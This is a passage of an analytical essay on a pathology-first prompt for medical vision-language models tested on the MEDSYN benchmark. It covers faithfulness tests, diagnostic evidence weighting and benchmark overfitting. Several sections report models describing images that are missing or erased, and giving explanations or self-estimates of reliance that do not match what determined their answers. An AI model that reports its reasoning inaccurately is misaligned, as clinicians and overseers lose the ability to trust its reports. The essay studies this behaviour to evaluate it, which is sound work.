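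Models also adjust somewhat for image quality without being told to. When Pan and colleagues blurred the photographs heavily, Qwen3-VL's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85.40% to 65.10%. When image and text conflicted, the share of its answers that matched the image fell from 47.25% to 3.20%. The second drop may be too large, but relying more on the text when the image is poor is reasonable. A fixed instruction to follow the image works against this adjustment, however blurred the image is.

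The priority could instead be set case by case. Zhang and colleagues made one source in each pair unreliable, then tried to identify the reliable one by removing each in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer dropped. This identified the reliable source 85.3% of the time. Steering towards that source raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when the researchers specified the right source. Pan and colleagues strengthened the bias only when the image alone and the text alone led to different predictions, but their detector mistook about a quarter of agreeing pairs for conflicts.

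In diagnosis, two sources that seem to disagree are often both right. The woman in Timișoara had both a mass in her lung and granulomas. Her CT scan and biopsy suggested different diseases, but both were accurate, and sarcoidosis explained both findings. On MC², by contrast, the animals are either zebras or wildebeests, so a model can ignore one source without losing anything it needs. Pan and colleagues say they have not tested cases in which each source holds part of the answer.

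Her two main pieces of evidence were also both images. The pathology-first prompt ranks one kind of image above others, while MC² and the tests built on it use conflicts between an image and text. The heads that Pan and colleagues found distinguish images from text. Nobody has shown that these heads, or an instruction, can make a model put a biopsy ahead of a CT scan when the two seem to disagree.

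## Does the reasoning change, or only the answer?

A model told to put a biopsy ahead of a CT scan will probably write that it did so, but this is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. MEDSYN's pathology-first prompt makes a sentence such as "the biopsy findings are decisive" a natural continuation, whatever determined the answer.

Models write such sentences even when there is no biopsy. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. When they added the kinds of instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models confidently described the missing image 90 to 100% of the time. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, including pathology slides, 200 times each. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Chen and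 colleagues could have looked for the same behaviour in any MEDSYN case without a microscopy image, where a model that described tissue would have been echoing the prompt.

An examiner can test faithfulness by changing only the image and checking whether the explanation and the answer change together. For the woman in Timișoara, the examiner could replace the photograph of granulomas with one of lung cancer. A faithful model would then describe cancer cells, and its diagnosis would move towards cancer. This requires the description to depend on the image and the answer to depend on the description. Most studies test only one of these links, or test the answer alone.

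### Swapping and erasing

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. One was the original model, and the other two had been trained further by rewarding right answers, one on text questions and the other on questions with images. Each version answered every question with the right image, with a plain grey one and with another image from the same benchmark. A program flagged explanations that made a visual claim, such as "irregular" or "in the left lung", that was not already in the question.

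Depending on the version, 68 to 74% of responses contained a visual claim. In 38 to 43% of all responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer when shown the wrong image, rising to 51 to 55% on PathVQA, the pathology benchmark. In one example, the question was whether the liver was normal, and both retrained versions answered yes when shown an abdominal CT. When shown a chest X-ray instead, the version trained on images answered that it could not tell. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray shows little of the liver, then described the liver's size and shape and called it normal.

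A model may give the same answer after the image changes even if its visual claim was based on the image. On a yes-or-no question, the same answer is often right for two different images, so even a model that read every image perfectly would often repeat its answer. The rate was lowest on PMC-VQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, where two images have the same correct answer less often.

Comparing the wording of the explanations does not solve this. In a follow-up paper, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's responses to real images and to scrambled copies. The answer was identical in 51.8% of cases, but the whole response was identical in only 0.3%, so almost every explanation changed whether or not the answer did. Researchers therefore have to check which findings the explanation cites.

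In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test whether each phrase in a model's response depends on the image. Their program finds the part of the image that a phrase seems to describe, disturbs that part and runs the model again. If the response still mentions "a mass in the right lung" after the program has hidden the mass, the model probably didn't base the phrase on that part of the image. But a phrase may also remain because the program disturbed the wrong spot, or because no single spot supports it, as with a correct statement that the lungs are clear. The program therefore also uses other clues, such as how well the phrase fits the image before and after the change. The method detects unsupported phrases, but it doesn't show whether a supported phrase determined the diagnosis.

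The strongest evidence on current models comes from Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They used software to paint over the lesion in 219 images, including colonoscopies, chest X-rays and brain MRIs, so that the right answer should change. In a control version of each image, they left the lesion intact and painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere. A model that reacts only to signs of editing would respond to both versions in the same way.

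Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered correctly on 82.9 to 88.8% of images that still showed the lesion, but they also reported the finding on 41.1 to 61.6% of images from which software had erased it. When the researchers tested three of the models on 150 of the cases with different prompts and settings, the models reported the erased finding 36.8 to 66.2% of the time, even with a prompt that urged caution.

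A specialist still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images. On the 20 that the specialists accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1%). Gurram and colleagues scored only answers, so the study doesn't show what the models would have written about the missing lesions. But an explanation supporting an answer that reported the finding would have had to describe something the specialist could not see.

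When shown a blank grey image, all nine models asked for a better image and none reported a finding. Gurram and colleagues explicitly offered that response in their instructions, which Asadi and colleagues had not done in their questions, so the apparent improvement since the earlier test may not be progress.

Training can make models decline invalid images more often. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested ten open models with black images and with wrong images from the same or another field. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid 45 to 88% of the time. Training them on examples of such images, with "decline" as the right response, reduced this to between 3 and 18%. Most remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, which in pathology would mean another patient's slide. Training also led one model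 to wrongly decline 3.5 to 25% of valid images across four training runs.

### From the explanation to the answer

The second link, from the description to the answer, is stronger. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, took the reasoning that two medical models had written about radiology images and changed one clinical detail, such as whether a mass was present. They put the edited reasoning in place of the original and had the model write only the answer. When the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content changed 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's.

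So the reasoning did affect the answers, at least on these yes-or-no questions. But LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged only 11 words, and changing "enlarged" to "normal" in such a short text nearly determines the answer. The answers followed the changed reasoning much less often when left and right were switched, in 17.2% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 47.4% for MedGemma.

The result also depends on how the researcher presents the text. When Bhowal and colleagues supplied the same edited reasoning as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med adopted its conclusion only 33.3% of the time. When they also replaced the image with a grey one in this format, both models switched answers more often, with MedGemma's rate rising by 12.4 percentage points. The original image had evidently kept the models from following the text in some cases.

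This makes invented findings more dangerous with a pathology-first prompt. If the prompt leads a model to write a confident description of tissue it has misread, that description can change the diagnosis. The explanation would then accurately show how the model reached its answer, but what it says about the patient would still be wrong.

### Grading the steps

Another approach is to compare a model's reasoning with a reference. *MedReaMM* did this for nine models, using cases whose published reports set out the reasoning from the evidence to the diagnosis. Each model received the history, the captioned images and the correct diagnosis, and was asked to explain how the evidence led to that diagnosis. GPT-5 then scored the explanation against the published reasoning. Models with higher scores also tended to diagnose better when they were not given the answer.

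This measures whether a model can justify a conclusion it has been given, which the developers call "post-hoc rationalization". It cannot show how the model reaches a diagnosis on its own. If a model were told that the woman in Timișoara had sarcoidosis, it could write a good account of granulomas from medical knowledge alone.

*PathReasoner-R1* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the reasoning that models write before they answer questions about pathology slides. One score measures agreement with a reference chain of reasoning, and another measures coherence. GPT-4o wrote the reference chains from pathology reports and databases of medical relationships, so the first score does not quite measure agreement with an expert's reasoning.

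Coherence was a poor guide to answer quality. Patho-R1, an earlier pathology model, scored 4.33 for coherence, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general model, scored 2.00. Patho-R1 scored only slightly higher for agreement with the reference (1.73 against 1.55), and its answers scored lower (1.88 against 2.02).

PathReasoner-R1, the researchers' own model, did best on both reasoning scores, but they had trained it partly to match the references. One of its training rewards is the overlap between the medical terms in its response and those in the reference. Leaving out partial credit for similar terms, this is

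$$R = \frac{2\,|E_{\text{model}} \cap E_{\text{reference}}|}{|E_{\text{model}}| + |E_{\text{reference}}|}$$

where each *E* is a set of terms. If the reference mentions granulomas and giant cells, and the model mentions both plus necrosis, the reward is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. The other rewards check the format and compare the response with the reference answer. None of them checks the response against the image. Jiang and colleagues did remove questions whose answer GPT-4o could work out from the wording alone, which makes it harder to score well without the slide.

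An explanation can get a good grade even if the model that wrote it never saw the image. Asadi and colleagues' small text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. Grading explanations is useful for catching medical errors, such as treating granulomas as proof of cancer, but testing whether the granulomas in the photograph affected the answer requires changing the photograph.

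### When stated reliance matches behaviour

The best evidence that models accurately report which input they rely on comes from MC², the benchmark of photographs with contradictory text. Zhang and colleagues prompted four models to explain whether they were relying on the image or the text in 100 conflicts. For each response, three annotators decided by majority vote which source the model reported using. The table compares the measured Vision Ratio with the share of responses that reported relying on the image.

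| Model | Measured Vision Ratio | Stated reliance on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 13.9% | 16.0% |

The two measures differ by only 2.7 points on average and rank the models in the same order, which would be very unlikely if the explanations were unrelated to behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues compare totals, which can agree even when individual cases do not. For example, a model that followed the image in 50 of 100 cases, but claimed to have followed it only in the other 50, would score 50% on both measures even though its explanation was wrong in every case.

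The conflicts also make it easy for a model to write an explanation that looks honest. When the photograph shows zebras and the text describes wildebeests, a model that answers "zebras" can hardly cite the text. In diagnosis, the answer seldom shows which input it came from. A model could answer "sarcoidosis" because of the biopsy, the history or the wording of the options, and its explanation could cite the biopsy in every case.

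A map of the model's attention can mislead in the same way as its words. Liu and colleagues, who call the problem "seeing but not believing", used everyday pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence. In one error, the model attended to the right region but gave an answer about a "nano receiver", apparently because that phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in its training text. A doctor who saw only the attention map would have thought the model had used the right evidence.

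Liu and colleagues then used the model's attention to make a mask that highlighted the same region of the picture, and gave the model the highlighted picture. Accuracy improved in several families of models, so the models had been attending to evidence that they were not fully using. Highlighting may also have made that evidence easier to read. The researchers did not test medical images.

### Four possible outcomes of an instruction

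A researcher could run the Timișoara case with and without the pathology-first instruction and ask for an explanation each time. The stated reasons count as changed only if the two explanations include different findings or give the same findings different weight.

| Diagnosis | Stated reasons | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change | The instruction may have worked as intended, or the model may have written new reasons to fit a new answer |
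| Changes | Stay the same | The instruction affected the answer in a way that the explanation doesn't reveal |
| Stays the same | Change | The change may be cosmetic, or the biopsy may have gained influence without reversing the diagnosis |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | The instruction had no visible effect, though the probabilities may have moved |

A cosmetic change is the easiest kind to mistake for success, because it would make a doctor more confident in an answer that was no better supported.

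Replacing the biopsy photograph with one of lung cancer, while keeping the instruction, helps to separate these possibilities. If the explanation still describes granulomas, the model is making them up or taking them from somewhere else in the case. If it describes cancer cells but the diagnosis and its probability barely change, the model has processed the new image but barely used it to reach the diagnosis. If the diagnosis and its probability shift towards cancer more than they do without the instruction, the instruction has increased the image's influence on the diagnosis.

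Chen and colleagues reported accuracy and shifts in probability for their prompt but did not grade any explanations. Lingshu's six extra correct answers could therefore belong in either of the first two rows of the table, and the results would not show any cosmetic changes.

Repeating the experiment and asking the models to explain their answers would also change the task. When *MedReaMM* asked models to reason step by step before diagnosing, Llama 4 Maverick included the main diagnosis among its first five suggestions in 49.0% of cases, up from 38.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three models in MEDSYN's prompt test, the figure fell from 20.2% to 11.8%. A fair comparison would have to ask for explanations both with and without the pathology-first instruction, and its result might not apply when the same model answers without explaining.

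## Is putting pathology images first sound diagnostic practice?

Even if a model obeyed the instruction perfectly, patients would benefit only if pathology images should come first. Chen and colleagues justify the priority in their prompt by calling these images the gold standard, meaning the best available test, against which doctors judge the others. That term fairly describes a pathologist's diagnosis of many cancers, but it poorly describes a small model's reading of a tissue photograph and is wrong for diseases that tissue alone can't identify.

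### The case for tissue

Doctors usually need to know what kind of cells a lump contains before they treat a cancer. They can see this in a tissue sample, while a scan shows only where the lump is and what shape it has. In *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues (2026) describe diagnosis from tissue as the foundation for classifying tumours and choosing treatment.

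Examining tissue often changes a doctor's initial diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, local pathologists disagreed with the dermatologist on 221 of 792 skin lesions. In 134 of these, the dermatologist had suspected melanoma and the pathologist ruled it out. In another 42, the pathologist found melanoma when the dermatologist's main diagnosis was something else. A panel of expert pathologists disagreed with the dermatologists on even more lesions (264), which suggests that most of the local pathologists' corrections were sound.

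Researchers also use pathology as the reference standard in studies of other tests. This favors pathology, because a study that counts the pathologist's diagnosis as correct cannot show that it is wrong. To learn how reliable the diagnosis is, researchers have to compare pathologists with one another.

### How often pathologists disagree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240. Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the diagnosis agreed by a panel of three experts, but this rate varied widely between diagnoses. The middle categories in the table are atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts.

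| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Elmore and colleagues caution that the overall figure may overstate pathologists' error rate in ordinary practice, because the study deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS (145 of the 240). *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, repeats this caution. The pathologists also had only one slide per case, the woman's age and the type of biopsy. But the panel's diagnoses were open to doubt too, since all three members had agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

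Pathologists don't always reach the same diagnosis when they see a case twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread their own breast cases after six months. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases.

Pathologists also agree less often on borderline skin cases. According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, they agreed only 50% of the time on cases between a severely abnormal mole and an early melanoma, and much more often on clearly benign or malignant ones. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls microscopy the "14-Karat Gold Standard" for such growths, and it does seem to be an imperfect standard.

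These borders matter for MEDSYN because Chen and colleagues made the wrong options close to the right diagnosis, such as a related tissue subtype. Their clinicians checked that the evidence in each case ruled out the three wrong options, but in ordinary practice the slide may not contain the answer.

### What the slide leaves out

A biopsy removes a small piece of tissue, and the needle may miss the most serious part of the disease. Rakha and colleagues give the example of a breast biopsy that shows only atypia, although surgery later finds invasive cancer. Even when the needle hits the tumour, the sample may not represent all of it. *Concordance of immunohistochemistry for predictive and prognostic factors in breast cancer* compared biopsies with the tissue that surgeons later removed from 923 patients. The two agreed on oestrogen receptor status in 97.83% of cases, but on HER2, a protein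 that guides the choice of drugs, in only 68%. These disagreements concern treatment markers, not whether the patient had cancer, but they show that a sample's reliability depends on what doctors are using it to find out.

For some diseases, even a perfect tissue sample is not enough to make a diagnosis. In the Timișoara case, a model that followed the instruction to base its diagnosis "primarily" on the tissue could rule out lung cancer but have little basis for choosing among the other three options, which all produce granulomas.

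According to Rakha and colleagues, a pathologist's duties include comparing the tissue with the clinical and imaging findings and acting on any mismatch. The pathология diagnosis that doctors call the gold standard therefore already includes some of the evidence that the prompt ranks below pathology images.

### What the history contributes

Chen and colleagues argue that a patient's history is often nonspecific, and that images and other test results distinguish better between diseases. They claim that such visual evidence raises doctors' confidence in the final diagnosis by more than 30%, citing a 1992 study by Peterson and colleagues. In that study, internists saw 80 outpatients with undiagnosed conditions and rated their confidence in the correct diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average rating was 7.1 after the history, 8.2 after the physical examination and 9.3 after laboratory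 tests. Confidence rose 31% overall, but half of that rise came from the physical examination, which MEDSYN supplies as text. The laboratory tests then raised confidence by 13%.

In the study's main result, however, the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of 80 patients (76%), the examination in 10 and the tests in nine. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) compares the figure for the history with those from two British studies, 82.5% and 56%. An Indian study with a similar design, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), found about 79%.

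These percentages somewhat overstate the history's contribution. Doctors always took the history first, so the tests could get credit only for diagnoses the doctors had not already made. Shapley values address this same problem of order. The patients were also ordinary outpatients, whose illnesses are easier to recognise from a conversation than those in MEDSYN's published cases. Still, the figures give little support to a general rule that puts the history second.

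Clinical information also affects how pathologists read a slide. Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues (2009), in *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, gave ten pathologists slides of 99 suspicious moles and melanomas. The pathologists made a diagnosis from the slide alone, then reconsidered it as the researchers revealed the patient's age and sex and the lesion's site, then the clinical diagnosis, and finally two kinds of photograph. All ten agreed on 36 lesions at the start and 51 at the end. More than half of the 87 changes of diagnosis came when the pathologists learned the age, sex and site.

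The pathologists' agreement does not show that they were right, because the same information could have led all ten to the same mistake, and there was no independent way to check their diagnoses. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that a tissue diagnosis is an "assessment of probability" rather than a true gold standard.

A randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), demonstrates this risk. 149 skin pathologists read the same slides twice, at least a year apart. Before the second reading, the researchers added another pathologist's diagnosis to some slides, always either more serious or less serious than the participant's own first diagnosis. Participants were 52% more likely to make their diagnosis more serious after seeing a more serious one than after seeing none, and 38% more likely to make it less serious after seeing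 a less serious one. Some abandoned a correct diagnosis. The effect was similar among participants who had said prior diagnoses did not influence them at all.

Another doctor's conclusion is more suggestive than a patient's age or symptoms, so the trial is not a reason to hide the history. In radiology, the history seems to help on balance. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review, found three studies that measured sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom the reader correctly identifies. Clinical information raised sensitivity in all three, in one from 38% to 84%.

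### Good evidence, poor reader

How much weight a slide deserves depends both on what the tissue shows and on how well the reader can see it. Likelihood ratios make the difference clear. A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in patients with a disease than in patients without it. If the findings are independent of each other apart from their link to the disease, the ratios multiply:

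$$\text{odds of A} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_{\text{history}} \times LR_{\text{slide}}$$

Suppose the prior probability of disease A is 50%, so the prior odds are 1. The history is evidence against A, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Two readers look at the slide, and both report that it favours A. The strong reader reports this for 95% of patients with A and 5% of patients without it, a ratio of 19. The weak reader reports it for 60% of patients with A and 40% of those without it, a ratio of 1.5.

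| Reader | Slide ratio | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 4.75 | 83% |
| Weak | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |

In this example, the slide should overrule the history only if the reader's ratio is above 4. The strong reader should therefore choose A despite the history, but the weak reader should not, and would be wrong in 73% of such cases if told to follow the slide. Both readers see the same tissue, so even if pathology is the gold standard, telling a reader to follow the slide can be bad advice.

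The instruction would help a model that reads slides well but gives them too little weight. Suppose the model has the strong reader's ratio of 19 but treats it as only 3. It then puts the probability of A at 43% and wrongly rejects A. Restoring the full weight would correct the answer. Chen and colleagues assume their models have this fault, but the large gains from experts' written findings suggest that the small models are closer to the weak reader.

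Likelihood ratios also show why a negative biopsy should get less weight than a positive one. If a needle misses the tumour in one in five patients with cancer, and patients without cancer always have a negative result, a negative biopsy has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. For a patient whose scan makes cancer 90% likely, it reduces the odds from 9 to 1.8, which is still a 64% chance of cancer. A rule that only puts pathology first does not distinguish between positive and negative results.

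### Wrong answers and reported reliance on images

One small study suggests that a model's heavy reliance on images may be associated with error. Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, 29 cases, each with brain or spinal scans, a short history and four possible diagnoses. They asked it to choose a diagnosis, explain the choice and state what percentages of its decision came from the images and the text.

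GPT-4V chose correctly in 22 cases. It attributed an average of 62.8% of the decision to the images when it was right and 76.7% when it was wrong. In all seven wrong answers, the figure was at least 70%. Sussan and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on images it could not interpret well and neglected the patient's history, which would have corrected it.

The percentages are the model's own estimates, though, and nothing in the study shows that they reflect what determined its answers. Sussan and colleagues acknowledge this. They ran each case only once and did not test the cases with the images or the text removed. The difficulty of the cases could also explain the pattern. If some histories contained few clues, the model would have had good reason to credit the images, and those cases would have been harder to solve.

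The separation between right and wrong answers is also surprisingly clean for 29 cases. If it held up in a much larger study, a doctor could catch most of the model's errors by asking it for a percentage, which is useful enough to make that study worth running. Until then, the result is a reason to test whether image-first instructions cause harm, but it doesn't show that they do.

### A fixed rule or a conditional one

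Putting pathology images first would make little difference for most patients. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, biopsy results agreed with the imaging in 707 of 766 cases. The rule matters mainly in the other 59. Of these, 13 were true conflicts and 46 were lesions of uncertain malignant potential, which call for further management such as a repeat biopsy or surgery. In these cases, the right response is often to get more evidence rather than trust the first sample.

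Ferrara and colleagues state a more careful rule: clinical information should never reverse a tissue diagnosis when the microscopic features are "clear-cut". The table compares a fixed priority with a conditional one of this kind.

| Situation | Fixed priority | Conditional priority |
|---|---|---|
| A clear image shows features specific to one disease | Follow the tissue | Follow the tissue |
| A clear image shows features of several diseases | Follow the tissue, which cannot settle the choice | Use the history and other tests to choose among them |
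| The image is blurred or the sample is too small | Follow the tissue | Give more weight to the other evidence |
| The tissue and the scan do not fit together | Follow the tissue | Report the mismatch and recommend another sample |

Which input should come first also depends on the question. Sussan and colleagues note that some brain conditions look distinctive on a scan, so relying mainly on the image may work for those. But a ring-shaped lesion has many possible causes, and the patient's age, immune status and location narrow them considerably.

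A conditional rule is harder for the model to follow, because it has to judge whether the image is clear and whether it has read the image correctly. Models that confidently describe missing images are unlikely to do this well. Instead of relying on the model's confidence, a developer could test the model on slides alone and calculate its likelihood ratios for each kind of diagnosis. The prompt could then prioritize slides only for the diagnoses where the model read them well.

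Chen and colleagues did not try a conditional rule. MEDSYN would be an easy test of a fixed rule, because its case selection excludes many of the situations where the two rules differ, such as when images are unreadable.

### What each error could do

Giving a good slide too little weight can lead doctors to miss a cancer or treat one that isn't there. In Timișoara, a woman with an inflammatory disease could have been treated for cancer if her doctors had trusted the scan over the biopsy.

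Relying on a misread slide can do the same kinds of damage. Rakha and colleagues describe how mistaking a harmless breast change for invasive cancer can lead to unnecessary surgery, and mistaking a rare breast tumour for an aggressive cancer can lead to unnecessary chemotherapy. A missed cancer may spread before anyone treats it. When experts reviewed 121 skin growths for *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, they changed five diagnoses from a benign mole to melanoma. If a model treats granulomas as proof of sarcoidosis when the patient has tuberculosis, the steroids used for sarcoidosis can make the infection worse.

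These harms are rarely equal, so the most probable diagnosis is not always the one to act on. In the earlier example, the weak reader should give disease A a probability of 27% and choose another answer on a multiple-choice test. But if missing A would be nine times as harmful as investigating it needlessly, a doctor should investigate whenever A's probability is above 10%. For this patient, the safest response to a doubtful slide would be a second reading or another biopsy, regardless of which input the prompt put first.

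## When does refining a prompt tune a benchmark instead of improving diagnosis?

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark by training it on similar questions, and a prompt writer can do much the same by hand. The writer runs the model on a set of cases, finds a weakness, adds an instruction to correct it and runs the same cases again. The model has not changed, but the prompt now reflects what the writer learned from those cases. If the score rises, the instruction may have corrected a general fault, or it may help only on the cases used to write it.

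Chen and colleagues found that the models responded too little to microscopy images in MEDSYN's 398 English cases, wrote the pathology-first prompt in response, and then scored it on the same cases. They mention no held-out cases. The resulting bias is probably small, because they chose microscopy based on how the models' probabilities moved, not because a prompt about microscopy had scored best. Still, both the gain in accuracy and the fall in the microscopy NMSE were measured on cases the researchers had already studied.

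It would be hard to run a separate test of the prompt with MEDSYN. The 54 Chinese cases were not used in the prompt results, but if the prompt changed one answer in ten, only about five would change. Even if all five went from wrong to right, the p-value would be 0.06. Chen and colleagues could also have written the prompt from half of the English cases and tested it on the other half, but chance would then typically shift the accuracy by about 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 points on the full set.

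### The best of ten useless prompts

Trying several prompts on the same cases makes the problem much worse. Suppose a prompt has no real effect on accuracy but changes one answer in ten, or about 40 of the 398. Each change is as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so the net gain is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √40, about 6.3 cases. A single useless prompt would match or exceed Lingshu's gain of six cases about one time in five.

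Now suppose a researcher tries ten such prompts and reports the best. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 9.7 \text{ cases} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of two useless prompts would gain 0.9 points on average, and the best of twenty would gain 3.0. The best of ten rewordings of one rule would gain somewhat less than the best of ten independent prompts, because the rewordings would change many of the same answers.

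Chen and colleagues report one new prompt, and nothing suggests that they picked it from several. The calculation matters more for people who adapt their method, because they can quickly reword the prompt and score each version on a public benchmark. Testing the highest-scoring prompt on new cases removes the bias that comes from selecting it. If the prompt doesn't help, its average gain on those cases is zero, however many other prompts it outscored earlier.

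New cases do not help much if there are too few of them. The earlier estimate of about 3,500 cases comes from an approximate formula for a paired test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the gain:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

where *d* is the share of answers that change (0.10) and *g* is the true gain in accuracy (0.015). MEDSYN's English cases span ten years of a journal series, or about 40 usable cases a year, so that source alone would take almost 90 years to supply enough.

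With 398 cases, a test could reliably detect only gains of about 4.4 percentage points or more. It would detect a true gain of 1.5 points about one time in seven, and the measured gain would then be larger than the true one. For example, if 40 answers change between right and wrong, at least 27 must change for the better to reach significance, a net gain of 14 cases, or 3.5 points.

Small groups within a benchmark are even noisier. Chen and colleagues report that medical models scored 64.10% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, while commercial models scored 60.00%. Their figures imply that this group has only 13 cases, so the gap is about half a case per model. That is weak evidence for their suggestion that medical training captured the physiology of those fields particularly well.

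### What MEDSYN's questions reward

A prompt can also raise a benchmark score for reasons that would hold on any number of similar cases but not in a clinic. MEDSYN's wrong options may be one such reason. GPT-5 listed possible diagnoses for each case and chose three wrong ones. Chen and colleagues told it to choose diagnoses that were plausible given the patient's history, imaging and laboratory results. They did not list pathology separately, but elsewhere they class it as a kind of imaging, so GPT-5 may have had the biopsy findings too.

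MEDSYN's wrong options are designed to fit the history, so the evidence that rules them out must usually be in the scans, laboratory results or tissue. A prompt that gives the history less weight could therefore raise scores on MEDSYN even if the history is valuable in practice. When a wrong option is a close tissue subtype of the right answer, the tissue may be the only evidence that distinguishes them.

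For the woman in Timișoara, a pathology-first rule would look useful if the alternatives to sarcoidosis were three kinds of lung cancer, and nearly useless if they were three other diseases that produce granulomas, even though the patient and the slide would be the same.

Case selection may also favour the rule. Chen and colleagues left out unreadable images and unsettled cases, and published case records tend to end with a firm answer, often from a biopsy. It is unclear how often a biopsy settled the diagnosis in MEDSYN. The accuracy figures for each specialty imply that 60 of the 398 English cases come from haematology and oncology, where tissue usually matters most, and 88 from infectious and tropical medicine. But doctors in other specialties also rely on biopsies, and some cancers can be diagnosed without one.

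Suppose a pathology-first prompt corrects 5% of answers in cases where the tissue settles the diagnosis, and changes 5% from right to wrong in cases where it does not. Whether overall accuracy rises or falls then depends on the mix of cases in the benchmark.

| Setting | Cases that tissue settles | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 4.0% | 1.0% | +3.0 points |
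| Clinic | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% | −2.0 points |

Held-out cases from the same journals would show the same three-point gain. Testing on them can reveal whether a prompt fit the original cases by luck, but not whether the whole collection favours the rule.

### How far wording alone can move a score

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, measured how much small models' scores depend on how a question is phrased. They tested LLaVA, Gemma and a medical version of each (LLaVA-Med and MedGemma) on detecting brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and cancerous breast tissue. Each task had 100 images, half showing the disease, and 12 versions of the question.

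When "pneumonia" was option A and "no pneumonia" was option B, MedGemma classified 56 of the 100 chest X-rays correctly. When the researchers swapped the options, it classified 75 correctly. Based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, it identified 6 of the 50 pneumonias in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either. The X-rays were the same, so the model probably did not read them any better. The swap made it more likely to answer "pneumonia", which happened to help because it had been giving that answer too rarely.

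LLaVA-Med's results show how misleading such a shift can be. The model scored exactly 50% with all six versions that asked for a one-word answer. Its F1 scores show that it called every X-ray healthy with two of these versions and diseased with the other four. On a test where 70 of the 100 X-rays showed pneumonia, switching from a version that made it answer "healthy" to one that made it answer "diseased" would have raised its accuracy from 30% to 70%, even though it would still have ignored the images.

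The pathology-first prompt might similarly shift the models' diagnoses towards cancer. Chen and colleagues could check this by counting how often each model chose a cancer under the two prompts, including in cases without a tissue image.

A different prompt can also bring out information that a model has but fails to use. McLaughlin and colleagues had the models describe each image freely, then gave only the description to GPT-5.1 and asked it for the diagnosis. This raised F1 by 10 to 23 points on tasks of intermediate difficulty, but performance on the hardest tasks remained poor. On the breast tissue images, most models were near chance when they answered directly, so a prompt that ranked tissue first would have had little information to bring out.

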